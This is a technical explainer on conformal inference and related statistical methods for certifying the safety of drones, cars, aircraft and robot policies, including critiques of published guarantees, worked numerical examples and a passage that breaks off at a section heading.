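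Simpler formulas for the corrected rank are much more wasteful. One in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It raises the quantile level from 1 − δ to

1 − δ + √( ln(1/β) / 2k ),

where β is the allowed probability of an unlucky calibration set. For 200 flights and δ = β = 0.05, the level comes to 1.04, and since no quantile lies above 1, the bound is infinite. The formula needs about 640 flights before it gives any bound at all. A second formula in the survey does better for small δ, but it still needs about 340. Software can evaluate the binomial tail instantly, so the team has little reason to use either.

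Bounds of this kind are much older than conformal inference. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) trace them in the statistical literature back to 1945 and apply one to the cost of complete simulated runs. It bounds the value-at-risk, which is the level that the cost of a run exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. They assume that runs are i.i.d. and that the simulator reproduces the randomness of the real system exactly.

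They also warn against computing a bound for several policies and keeping the best one. If the drone team compares five flight controllers with 200 flights each, the winner may have the best bound only because its calibration set was lucky. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% error equally among the five bounds. Each bound then gets 1%, which raises the rank from 196 to 197 in the table above.

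### Three methods on one flight log

All three methods apply to the same 200 flights. Suppose the team set δ at 2% for the conformal bound before flying. The rank is ⌈201 × 0.98⌉ = 197, and the corresponding robustness value is 0.03. This is above zero, so any flight that meets the bound also satisfies the specification.

| Method | Result | What the probability covers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal bound, δ = 2% | Next robustness value at least 0.03, with probability 98% | The 200 flights and the next one |
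| Clopper-Pearson | Failure probability at most 3.8%, with 95% confidence | The 200 flights |
| Hypothesis test | Rejects a failure probability of 5% or more (p-value 0.009) | The 200 flights, if the true rate were 5% |

The 98% in the first row describes the procedure across all data sets, including those in which the bound comes out below zero. It does not apply specifically to the data sets in which the bound is positive, so the row does not show that the drone fails at most 2% of the time, which would be a much better result than 3.8%.

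Suppose the true failure probability is 3%. The bound at rank 197 is positive only if three flights or fewer violate the specification, which happens for about 15% of teams. For each of those teams, the next flight has a 3% chance of violating the specification, so it falls short of the bound at least 3% of the time. The other 85% of teams have negative bounds. Their next flights fall short less than 2% of the time on average, because a negative bound is easier to meet. Across all teams, the rate is 2%, as the theorem requires.

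The team can turn the 2% into a statement about the failure probability only if it also states a confidence level. The bound at rank 197 has coverage below 98% with probability 43%, so the team could claim a failure probability of at most 2% with only 57% confidence. To reach 95% confidence at the same rank, it must lower the claimed coverage to 96.2%. The claim then allows a failure probability of up to 3.8%, which is exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound.

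Conformal inference also accepts the same drones as the hypothesis test. The bound at rank 196 is the fifth lowest robustness value, which is positive only if at most four of the 200 flights violate the specification. Four is also the largest number of failures at which the test rejects a failure probability of 5%. Conformal inference adds the margin in metres.

The team must fix δ before the flights. After seeing three violations, it could choose the smallest δ that still gives a positive bound, which is 4/201, or 1.99%. If every team did this and reported that δ as a limit on the failure probability, and the true probability were 3%, 44% of the reported limits would be too low. The limit would be a reasonable estimate, but it would not provide useful confidence.

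### The dispute over binary scores

Coppola and Mazo argue that several published safety certificates are based on a confusion between these two kinds of statement. They call the reasoning incorrect in three works that applied calibration-conditional conformal prediction to the safety of control systems, including the 2023 paper by Vincent and colleagues. Coppola and Mazo's proof uses the smallest example that shows the problem.

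Suppose each of two calibration runs is scored 1 if it violates the specification and 0 if it does not, and the bound is the smaller score. If both runs violate the specification, the bound is 1, which allows the next run to either succeed or fail. Otherwise the bound is 0, and the prediction is that the next run will succeed. By Vovk's theorem, for any E between 0 and 1, the two calibration runs will, with probability at least E², produce a prediction that is right with probability at least 1 − E.

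If E is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a coverage of at least 10% in at least 81% of data sets. Suppose the system fails 95% of the time. Both calibration runs then fail in about 90% of data sets, and the method makes an empty prediction, which is always right. In the remaining 10%, it predicts success and is right only 5% of the time. The theorem holds because 90% is more than 81%, but only the empty predictions reach the guaranteed coverage. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem gives a guarantee on how often the predictions reach that coverage and does not estimate the failure probability.

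Coppola and Mazo then consider an engineer who sees one success and one failure. The prediction is "success", and the engineer might claim that the failure probability is at most 90%, with 81% confidence. They reject this claim because the true failure probability is 95%, which is never between 0 and 90%, however often the engineer repeats the experiment.

This objection is correct if the engineer reports a limit of 90% whatever the data. It does not hold if the engineer reports that limit only when the prediction is "success", and otherwise reports that the failure probability could be anything up to 100%. A claim at 81% confidence may be wrong in up to 19% of data sets. If the true failure probability is 95%, the 90% limit is wrong, but the engineer reports it in only 10% of data sets. For any true value above 90%, the engineer reports the wrong limit in less than 19% of data sets, and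 for any value up to 90%, both reports are correct. The procedure therefore meets the definition of a confidence interval that Coppola and Mazo use.

Conformal inference still gives a poor bound on the failure probability. For two runs at 81% confidence, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 56% after no failures, 90% after one failure and 100% after two. The corresponding conformal limits are 90%, 90% and 100%. The first two are the same because the conformal method checks only a single rank. An engineer who wants to bound the failure probability should count the failures and use Clopper-Pearson, as Coppola and Mazo recommend.

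In the 2023 paper, Vincent and colleagues describe their bound on the failure probability as analogous to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Coppola and Mazo say that their example disproves this, but it shows only that one rank, fixed in advance, does not produce the Clopper-Pearson limit. An engineer can instead test every possible limit in turn, using the rank that suits each one, and keep the lowest limit that passes. This procedure gives exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is valid however the engineer reached it. Coppola and Mazo leave open whether some other form of conformal prediction could estimate a failure probability.

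### Mapping a range of system parameters

So far the team has treated all flights as draws from one distribution and asked about the next one. A designer may also want to know which conditions are safe, such as which combinations of starting position and speed. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) extends the 2020 work by Fan and colleagues on this problem. Each sample pairs a parameter value, drawn from the designer's chosen distribution, with the robustness value of its simulated trajectory.

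For a given region of parameter values, the method has four steps:

1. Draw m parameter values from the region, simulate each one and compute its robustness value.
2. Use half of the results to train a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the robustness value directly from the parameters.
3. On the other half, compute the surrogate's absolute errors, and let d be the error at rank ⌈(m/2 + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.
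4. Find the lowest and highest predictions of the surrogate anywhere in the region, and widen this range by d on each side.

The score is now the surrogate's error instead of the negative robustness value, but the rank argument is the same. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration half and one new parameter value, the new robustness value lies within d of its prediction, and therefore inside the widened range. The method labels the region safe if the whole range is above zero and unsafe if the whole range is below zero. If the range includes zero, the method splits the region into smaller ones and repeats the steps with new simulations, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

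The bound remains valid when the surrogate is poor, but the surrogate's large errors make d large and widen the range, so the region is more likely to stay undecided.

In one experiment, Qin and colleagues tested the method on the "mountain car", a standard problem in which an underpowered car must first roll backwards to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The parameters were the car's starting position and velocity, and the specification required it to reach the goal within ten seconds. They ran 100 simulations per region with δ = 0.05. That leaves 50 for calibration, so d is the second largest calibration error. The method examined 457 regions when it halved undecided regions along a random dimension, and 364 when it split them at the point where the surrogate was least certain. In both cases it labelled about 89% of the parameter space safe and 11% unsafe, and left nothing undecided.

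The preprint by Fan and colleagues, which reports the same percentages, helps explain why no region remained undecided. In their experiments, when a region reached the minimum size without a decision, they counted it as unsafe if they could find one violation in it. Some "unsafe" regions may therefore contain mostly safe starting points. This might also explain why the method labelled 96% of the space unsafe for an F-16 system that avoids collisions with the ground. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this map matches a dense grid of simulations less well than their others, and they blame the surrogate. However, a poor surrogate should leave regions undecided, not mislabel them.

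Building the map for the mountain car took 36,400 simulations, 100 for each of 364 regions, because the prototype did not reuse simulations when it split a region. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis test could certify a system with fewer runs, but it would not show the designer where the safe conditions are.

### Does the method work with any number of samples?

Qin and colleagues contrast their method with statistical model checking, which prescribes how many simulations to run. They say theirs can potentially give the required guarantee "with any number of samples", because a less accurate surrogate only produces a wider interval. This is true only if the interval may be infinite. For δ = 0.05, the calibration half must contain at least 19 runs, so an even split needs at least 38 simulations per region. With fewer, the correct value of d is infinity, and the method cannot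 label any region safe or unsafe.

Some of their own experiments fall below this minimum. For an artificial pancreas, they used ten simulations per region, which leaves five for calibration. The formula requires the sixth smallest of these five errors, which does not exist. Using the largest error gives a coverage of only 5/6, or 83%. They nevertheless label the whole parameter space safe in four of the five pancreas tests, at a stated level of 95%. Ten simulations per region cannot support that level unless the software divided the data differently from the published algorithm.

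Another of their comparisons suggests that sample size matters in practice. They checked the conformal labels against a direct estimate of the value-at-risk in each region. With 100 or more simulations per region, the two methods disagreed on at most 2.5% of regions. In one version of the comparison with only five simulations per region, the two methods disagreed on five of seven regions. The paper reports a maximum disagreement below 5%, but this is true only for the larger samples.

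Even with enough simulations, the rank argument proves only that the joint probability that a region is labeled "safe" and a new run in it fails is at most 5%. The paper's theorem makes the stronger claim that if the range is above zero, a new parameter value from the region satisfies the specification with probability at least 95%. Because the range depends on the calibration runs, this claim applies a guarantee that holds on average to a particular result, the same step that causes trouble with the drone's 2% bound.

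The difference can be large. Suppose 6% of the parameter values in a region lead to a violation, and the surrogate predicts the same positive value everywhere, with an error that exceeds this value only at the violating points. With 50 calibration runs, the method labels the region safe if at most one run is a violation, which happens about 19% of the time. In a map of several hundred regions, a designer should expect some such labels to be wrong.

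The correction is the one the drone team used. If each region has 59 calibration runs and d is the largest error among them, each label holds with 95% confidence for the runs actually drawn. To have the same confidence that all the labels hold at once, the designer can set a maximum number of regions in advance and divide the 5% chance of failure among them. With a limit of 364 regions, each region needs 174 calibration runs, in addition to the runs that train the surrogate.

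## Predicting a violation while a run is under way

The bounds so far apply to a run that has not started, but the team knows more once a flight is under way. A flight is probably safer than average if the drone has spent ten seconds in open space, and less safe if it has just entered a cluttered corner. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann and colleagues use the observed part of a run to predict the rest, then bound the robustness value of the whole run. They do this because a system certified before deployment as safe in 99% of runs may still encounter one of the other 1%.

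Older runtime monitors check whether every possible continuation of a run satisfies the specification, or whether every one violates it. The result is often inconclusive, because a drone that has flown safely for ten seconds could still satisfy or violate the specification. A monitor that predicts the continuation can give a result sooner, but it needs a margin for errors in the prediction.

### The data and the predictor

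Each sample is again a complete trajectory, drawn independently from the distribution D. The engineer splits the samples into a training set and a calibration set. A predictor trained on the training set takes the states up to the current time t and predicts the state at each of the next H time steps, where H is just large enough to determine whether the run satisfies the specification. Lindemann and colleagues use an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of what came before. The bound is valid for any predictor, but a poor one makes it looser.

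The engineer cuts every calibration trajectory at time t, predicts the remainder, and compares the prediction with what happened. The new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories, and the predictor was trained on neither. The new run's prediction error is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors.

### The direct method

Let x̂ be the observed states followed by the predicted ones. The specification assigns this mixed trajectory a robustness value ρ(x̂), which may differ from the true value ρ(x). The nonconformity score is the difference,

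R = ρ(x̂) − ρ(x),

which is positive when the prediction was too optimistic. With k calibration trajectories, C is the score at rank ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The first theorem follows from the rank argument:

P(ρ(X) ≥ ρ(x̂) − C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the calibration trajectories and the new run. If ρ(x̂) is greater than C, the lower bound is positive and the monitor certifies the run. Otherwise it reaches no conclusion. To predict a violation with the same confidence, the engineer would reverse the sign of the score and check whether an upper bound on the robustness value is below zero.

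The predictor does not depend on the specification, so if the team raises the required clearance from 0.5 m to 0.7 m, it has to recompute the calibration scores but not retrain the network. In their 2024 survey, Lindemann and colleagues contrast this with a method that trains a model to predict a quantile of the robustness value. Such a model is easier to train than a trajectory predictor, but the team has to train a new one for each new specification.

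### The indirect method

The indirect method starts with the states. For each future time step τ, the score is the distance between the predicted and the actual state, and C_τ is the score at rank ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ/H)⌉. Each step has an error probability of δ/H, so by the union bound

P(‖X(τ) − x̂(τ)‖ ≤ C_τ for every future step τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This puts a ball of radius C_τ around each predicted state. The engineer then finds the lowest margin anywhere in each ball for every inequality in the specification, and combines these margins with the usual minimum and maximum rules. For states already observed, the engineer uses the actual margin. The result is a worst-case robustness value ρ̄, and the second theorem is

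P(ρ(X) ≥ ρ̄) ≥ 1 − δ.

The engineer must first rewrite the formula without "not", because negation turns a lower bound into an upper one. Finding the lowest margin in a ball can be a hard optimisation problem, but it is simpler when the margin is a distance. If the drone is within C_τ metres of its predicted position, its distance from a fixed obstacle differs from the predicted distance by at most C_τ. Subtracting C_τ from the predicted margin therefore gives a lower bound on the actual margin.

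### One flight under both methods

Suppose the drone has three seconds left to fly and has stayed at least 1.5 m from every obstacle so far. To keep the arithmetic short, the state is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the team predicts it once a second. It trained the predictor on other flights and uses the 200 logged flights for calibration, with δ = 0.05. (The distances and errors are invented.)

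The predicted distances are 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3 m, so the predicted robustness value is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For the direct method, the team sorts the 200 errors in the robustness value and takes the one at rank 191. If this error is 0.25, the lower bound is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and the monitor certifies the flight.

For the indirect method, each second has an error probability of 0.05/3. The rank is ⌈201 × (1 − 0.05/3)⌉ = 198, so the team takes the third largest error for each second:

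| Seconds ahead | Predicted distance | Error at rank 198 | Lowest distance in the region | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 m | 0.20 m | 1.20 m | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.9 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.3 m | 0.70 m | 0.60 m | 0.10 |

The worst-case robustness value is −0.05, and the monitor does not certify the flight.

The higher rank is only part of the difference, because the indirect method also counts harmless errors. Suppose the predictor gave distances of 2.0, 0.8 and 1.5 m from the obstacle in one calibration flight, and the drone's actual distances were 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 m. The state error in the first second is 0.8 m, but the closest approach is 0.8 m in both cases, so the error in the robustness value is zero. The indirect method also counts errors in which the drone stayed further from the obstacle than predicted.

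In return, the table shows the team when the drone may come too close. Here that is two seconds from now, so the drone could slow down or choose another path before then. The direct method gives a single figure, 0.15, for the whole flight.

The indirect method also needs more data. If the team predicted all 30 states that the drone records in three seconds, each state's region would have an error probability of 0.05/30, and the method would need at least 599 calibration flights. With 200, every region would be infinitely large. The direct method needs 19 flights however long the prediction is.

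### The aircraft and the car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid the ground. They drew the starting altitude, speed and orientation at random and used 1,520 trajectories for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. After 2.3 seconds of flight, the monitor had to predict whether the aircraft would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds (200 time steps). They set δ at 0.05.

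The direct method's lower bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs. Neither method certified a run that went on to violate the specification. The indirect method's lower bounds were further from the true values, partly because it used a higher rank. With δ/200 per step and 5,680 calibration trajectories, the rank was 5,680, so the radius of each region was the largest error in the calibration set. The direct method used the 284th largest score.

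The second experiment used a simulated car that had to keep to its lane in a long left turn, with random starting positions and noise in its control input. One controller learned to imitate an expert. The other used a control barrier function, a condition designed to keep the car within a safe set of states, also learned from expert demonstrations. The experiment used 700 trajectories from each controller for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One specification required the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first ten seconds. Under the other, whenever the car's distance from the centre reached 1.25, it had five seconds to begin a five-second period below that value.

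| System and specification (direct method) | Test runs in which the bound held | Certified runs that violated the specification |
|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 of 100 | 0 |
| Car, imitation controller, lane limit | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Car, barrier controller, lane limit | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Car, imitation controller, recovery | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Car, barrier controller, recovery | 92 of 100 | 2 |

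The middle column is the better check, because a monitor that never certified anything would have zeros in the last column. The 92 is not a cause for concern, since with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs, a result that low or lower occurs by chance about one time in six. Each row's 100 test runs also share one calibration set, so they are not a strict test of the theorem, as Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge.

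The car experiments did not include the indirect method, because the simulator runs in real time and data collection was slow. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the method can produce finite prediction regions for at most ten time steps.

### What the guarantee means for the current run

The monitor uses the observed part of the run, but its 95% guarantee is still an average over all runs. Suppose 10% of flights enter a narrow corridor before time t, where the predictor is much less accurate. If the bound fails in 40% of these flights and 1% of the others, it fails in 4.9% of all flights, so the guarantee holds. A team can see that a drone is in the corridor, but the stated probability remains 95% even though the bound holds in only 60% of such flights.

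The team can improve on this by deciding in advance to rank corridor flights only against other corridor flights. About 20 of the 200 calibration flights would qualify, just above the minimum of 19, so the bound would use the largest error among them. No method can do this for every possible beginning of a flight without further assumptions, because no two flights begin exactly the same way.

According to the paper's theorems, a run whose computed lower bound is positive satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − δ. As with the maps of safe regions, the proof of the direct theorem supports only a weaker claim, that at most a fraction δ of all runs both receive this certificate and violate the specification. If δ is 5% and the monitor certifies 20% of runs, up to a quarter of the certified runs could fail.

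A certificate adds information only if δ is well below the system's overall failure rate. The drone violated its specification in 1.5% of the logged flights. If that is close to the true rate, a monitor that certified every flight regardless of its data would meet a limit of δ = 5%. The 200 flights are just enough for δ = 0.5%, at which C equals the largest calibration error.

Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest δ at which the monitor certifies the current run. This δ behaves like a p-value, in that for any fixed number a, the chance that a run violates the specification and receives a δ of a or less is at most a. It is not the probability that the current run will fail, because their theorem requires a δ fixed in advance.

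The guarantee also covers only one prediction, made at one fixed time. A team that checks the drone at ten moments and wants all ten bounds to hold together must either divide δ among them or calibrate a single score that combines all ten errors.

### Prediction regions in a planner

A planner can use the same kind of region to keep a robot away from moving people. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) assume that the robot does not change how the pedestrians walk. Each of their samples, unlike the monitor's, is the joint trajectory of all the pedestrians in a scene and excludes the robot's own movements.

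The planner is a model predictive controller. At each time step it computes a sequence of movements for several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new positions. A network predicts where each pedestrian will be, and calibration gives a radius C_τ for each future step, with an error probability of δ/T for a task of T steps. If the robot must stay 0.5 m from everyone, the planner imposes

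distance from the robot to the predicted position at step τ ≥ 0.5 + C_τ.

If a pedestrian is within C_τ of the predicted position, the robot is then at least 0.5 m from that person. For other requirements, the planner multiplies C_τ by an upper bound on how fast the margin can change as a pedestrian moves.

The first theorem covers a robot that plans once at the start and follows that plan to the end. If a plan exists, the robot keeps its distance from the pedestrians at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, with the probability taken over both the calibration trajectories and the new pedestrians. However, predictions many steps ahead are poor, so the prediction regions become large and may leave no route between them.

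The second theorem covers a robot that plans again at every step. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan, so the safety guarantee needs only the T one-step-ahead regions to be correct. These are much smaller than the regions further ahead, which just help the robot find a good route.

This theorem assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step, which depends on how the pedestrians move. If the planner sometimes fails, the proof shows only that at most a fraction δ of runs both have a solution at every step and end in a violation. The engineer still has to decide what the robot should do when no solution exists.

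In the first experiment, three simulated pedestrians crossed the robot's path. Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 trajectories for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with δ = 0.05 and 20 steps of an eighth of a second. The pedestrians stayed inside all 20 regions predicted at the start in 498 of the 500 test trajectories (99.6%), so the regions were larger than a 95% guarantee requires. Replanning reduced the average penalty for high speeds and long routes from 414 to 367.

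The second experiment placed a car at a simulated intersection with four pedestrians. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, the car violated its safety distance in one of 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues say this confirms the theorem, but the controller they ran was not quite the one the theorem describes:

- Each run lasted 60 steps, but they computed the regions for 30. At the resulting error probability of 1/600 per step, the union bound gives 90% safety over the full run, not 95%.
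- For each number of steps ahead, they used the smallest radius found at any time in the run, because the radii were similar.
- They let the planner break the distance constraint at a penalty, so that it would always have a solution.

The 100 test runs are better evidence than the theorem here. One failure in 100 independent runs gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 4.7% on the failure probability, with 95% confidence, regardless of any shortcuts in the controller. The regions are useful for designing such a controller, which the calculation doesn't help with.

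### Avoiding the union bound over time steps

The pedestrians stayed inside their regions far more often than necessary because the union bound treats the errors at different steps as if they never occurred together. In fact, a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is usually far from the predicted position for several steps in a row. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore give each trajectory a single score, the largest of its weighted errors:

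R = max(α₁R₁, ..., α_T R_T),

where R_t is the prediction error at step t and α_t is a weight. Conformal inference then gives one bound C on this score. If R is at most C, the error at every step t is at most C/α_t, so the regions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. There is nothing to divide by T, and the minimum number of calibration trajectories for a 95% guarantee returns to 19.

Prediction errors usually grow with time, so with equal weights the errors at the last step would dominate, and the region for the first step would be as large as the region for the last. Cleaveland and colleagues instead choose weights that sum to 1 and minimise the 95% quantile of the scores. They do this on a separate part of the data, because tuning the weights on the calibration trajectories would make those trajectories' scores too low. Encoding the maximum exactly requires yes-or-no variables,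 which make the optimisation slow as the data grows. The team proves that a simpler problem without these variables has the same optimal value.

They compared the two approaches in 100 random splits of the data:

| Prediction task | Average coverage, weighted maximum | Average coverage, union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, 20 steps | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F-16 altitude, 25 steps | 95.3% | 99.3% |

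The target was 95%, so the higher figures in the last column mean the regions were larger than necessary. The reduction in size was greater for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to a few very large prediction errors, which affect the union bound more because it uses a more extreme quantile.

Finding the weights leaves less data for calibration. For the F-16, using 400 of the 1,000 trajectories to find the weights, instead of 100, made the regions slightly smaller but raised the standard deviation of the coverage from about 0.8 to 0.95 percentage points.

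The indirect method of runtime verification is still conservative when a single score replaces the union bound, because it assumes that every state is at the worst point of its region for every part of the specification, which rarely happens. In their 2024 survey, Lindemann and colleagues tested it on another F-16 task, which required a minimum altitude and a limit on speed close to the ground. They repeated the experiment 500 times with 700 calibration trajectories each. The indirect method's bound held far more often than the 95% target, while the direct method's bound held in 93.4% of cases, a little below the target.

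Copula methods model how the errors at different steps depend on each other, but Cleaveland and colleagues say that they need a lot of extra calibration data. Adaptive conformal inference enlarges the prediction regions after a miss and shrinks them after a success, while the system is in use. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) builds a planner on this idea. The guarantee then applies to the average error rate over a long period, which Cleaveland and colleagues consider too weak for a self-driving car. A low average could still include several misses in the same few seconds.

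### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

For a robot arm that folds towels or picks up objects, it is hard to write a specification in terms of distances or to predict the next hundred camera images. Recent detectors instead compute a failure score at each time step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold set using conformal inference.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful runs because failures take too many forms to collect in advance. In one simulated task, a robot that had to place a square on a peg dropped it early, dropped it late, tilted it in several ways or never picked it up. Its best-performing score comes from a network that transforms the robot's observations into random noise. Familiar observations produce noise with a known bell-shaped distribution, so an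 unusually large value suggests the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

The threshold varies over time, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes on an object may be unusual while the arm is moving freely. The method, called functional conformal prediction, averages the score over successful runs at each time step and adds a margin. To set the margin, it reduces each calibration run to one number, the largest scaled amount by which the run's score exceeds the average at any time step. This number is similar to the weighted maximum of Cleaveland and colleagues, and it also avoids a union bound over time.

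The resulting guarantee limits false alarms. With probability at least 1 − α over the calibration runs and a new successful run, the score stays below the threshold for that entire new run. The guarantee does not cover failed runs, because the calibration set contains none, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. The PAC-Bayes predictor of Farid and colleagues can also limit missed failures, but only if its data include failures.

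A robot in an unfamiliar situation does not always fail. Xu and colleagues trained one policy to wipe up spills with white and grey towels and tested it with a green one. The robot often failed, but it could still succeed. The distinction between unfamiliarity and failure matters more for vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and are meant to attempt tasks they were not trained on. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% at new ones.

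The SAFE detector learns from both successful and failed runs. It reads the internal activations of the robot's own model, which tend to fall in the same region when the robot is failing, whatever the task. Each training run needs only a label of success or failure, not the time of the failure. The comparison below uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores would get 50%.

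| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, LSTM | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Distance to the most similar training examples | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Noise score from FAIL-Detect | 79.7% | 71.0% |

These are averages over four combinations of robot model and simulated test suite. The advantage on new tasks is moderate and uneven. In one combination, an older method that samples ten actions at every step reached 85.3%, slightly above both versions of SAFE. Even at 78%, the detector ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order, and changing the threshold cannot correct this.

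SAFE uses the same time-varying threshold as FAIL-Detect, and the paper states that a score above it indicates failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α". This again confuses the probability of an alarm given success with the probability of success given an alarm. If a policy fails in 2% of runs and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches three quarters of the failures, only about 23% of its alarms occur in runs that fail.

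The 1 − α guarantee on false alarms does not extend to new tasks, where the detector is most needed. The calibration runs come from tasks used in training, and successful runs of a new task may have higher scores. The developers also used the calibration data to choose between versions of the detector, when it should have been reserved for setting the threshold. The difference between tasks does not affect the ranking results, because they do not depend on the threshold.

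Later work has kept this basic design. *FailureSpot* (2026) aims to identify when a failure begins, but it still calibrates its threshold on successful runs of familiar tasks and then tests it on new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make the detector more robust by using contrast sets (groups of closely matched cases) in both training and calibration.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) scores each short window of recent images and movements against a single fixed threshold, calibrated on successful runs. The engineer has to decide whether one calibration sample is a window or a whole run. If 99% of windows from successful runs score below the threshold and each run contains 100 windows, anywhere from 1% to 100% of successful runs could raise a false alarm. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating on only the highest score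 from each successful run, so that the false-alarm limit applies to whole runs.

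## Extending sampled guarantees to reachable sets and camera-based control

A team may have its drone's equations of motion and full control program, and lack only a description of how the camera's neural network makes mistakes. Treating the whole drone as a black box discards that knowledge. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain why one method rarely suits both the known dynamics and the perception. Physical models of a sensor miss effects such as laser rays reflecting off a surface, and artificial images generated by a trained network may not match the real world. Purely statistical methods capture these effects but often don't use the equations of motion, so their guarantees can be much more cautious than necessary.

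The compromise is to sample the perception errors and compute the motion. This can also save test time, because taking a thousand pictures from known positions is usually easier than flying a thousand missions. The computation often produces reachable sets. The reachable set for a given time contains every state the system could be in at that time if it starts in a given set of states and its perception errors stay within given limits. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, no run that meets these conditions can fail.

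### Interval probabilities for a perception network

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build a model of the whole system from single images. Each sample is one estimate that the perception system makes with the robot in a known state. The construction has four steps:

1. Divide the possible states into small tiles and the possible estimates into bins.
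2. Collect estimates in each tile, count how many fall in each bin, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each bin.
3. For each combination of tile and bin, use the known controller and dynamics to find the tiles the robot could enter next.
4. Compute the lowest probability of satisfying the specification that is consistent with all of this.

The model is an interval Markov decision process. In a Markov chain, a system moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. A Markov decision process adds choices that have no probabilities. They arise here because a tile contains many positions, and the robot's next tile can depend on which one it occupies. The interval version also replaces each probability with a range. In step 4, a program called a model checker assumes the worst choices and the worst probabilities within the ranges.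 If the result is 1 − β, the theorem is

P(a new run satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − β) ≥ 1 − α,

where the outer probability is over the collected estimates and the inner one is over the new run.

Assuming the worst in every tile makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a robot must cross 20 tiles, one misread image in any of them causes a failure, and the network reads all 200 test images in each tile correctly. With two bins ("right" and "wrong") and α = 0.05, the lower limit on the probability of a correct reading is 0.0125^(1/200), or 97.8%, in each tile. The model checker multiplies the 20 limits and guarantees a success probability of only 65%. If the same 4,000 images had come from 200 complete runs without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the success probability would have been 98.5%.

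The first experiment shows a similar gap. A simulated agent in a 12 × 12 square had to come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting either of two walls. It had its exact position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and α = 0.05, the guaranteed success probability was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point close to the goal. In a later comparison, the model's lower bound was 58%, but the agent succeeded in all 1,000 test runs in the training environment. Those runs support a success probability of at least 99.47% with 99% confidence.

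Unlike those 1,000 runs, the model also gives a bound for each starting tile. The team can use it to check a new specification or controller without collecting new images, because the estimates in each tile do not depend on how the robot got there.

The second experiment used the mountain car, with a network that estimated the car's position from a noisy image. Peper and colleagues divided position and velocity into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images in each. They obtained a guarantee of 99.91% that the car would reach the goal within 200 steps, but this was for starting points such as position 0.2 at top speed, which is only a few steps from the goal at 0.45. They acknowledge that systems with nonlinear dynamics are hard to verify this way, because large tiles make the bound too cautious and small ones make the model too big. The number of tiles also grows exponentially with the number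 of state variables. Dividing each of two variables into 24 intervals gives the 576 tiles, and dividing six variables the same way would give 191 million.

The stated confidence is too high in both experiments because the algorithm divides α among the bins within each tile but not among the tiles. With 576 tiles and α = 0.05, an average of up to 29 tiles could have a wrong interval, whereas the theorem requires all the intervals to be right simultaneously with 95% confidence. Dividing α among the tiles as well would correct this but widen the intervals. For a perception error that never occurs in 100 mountain-car images, the upper limit would rise from 5.9% to 12.2%.

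Step 3 also has a weakness, because the algorithm computes the robot's movement only from the corners of each tile and bin, and a learned controller might choose a different action in the middle. In the tests, the model still included all the observed behaviour of the real system.

A further assumption is that the perception error at each step is independent of the errors at other steps. Suppose the sun shines into the camera in one run in ten, and the network misreads every image in those runs. Under the model, each step would have a 10% chance of a misreading, and ten misreadings in a row would be almost impossible, although they occur in 10% of runs.

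### Checking the model in a new environment

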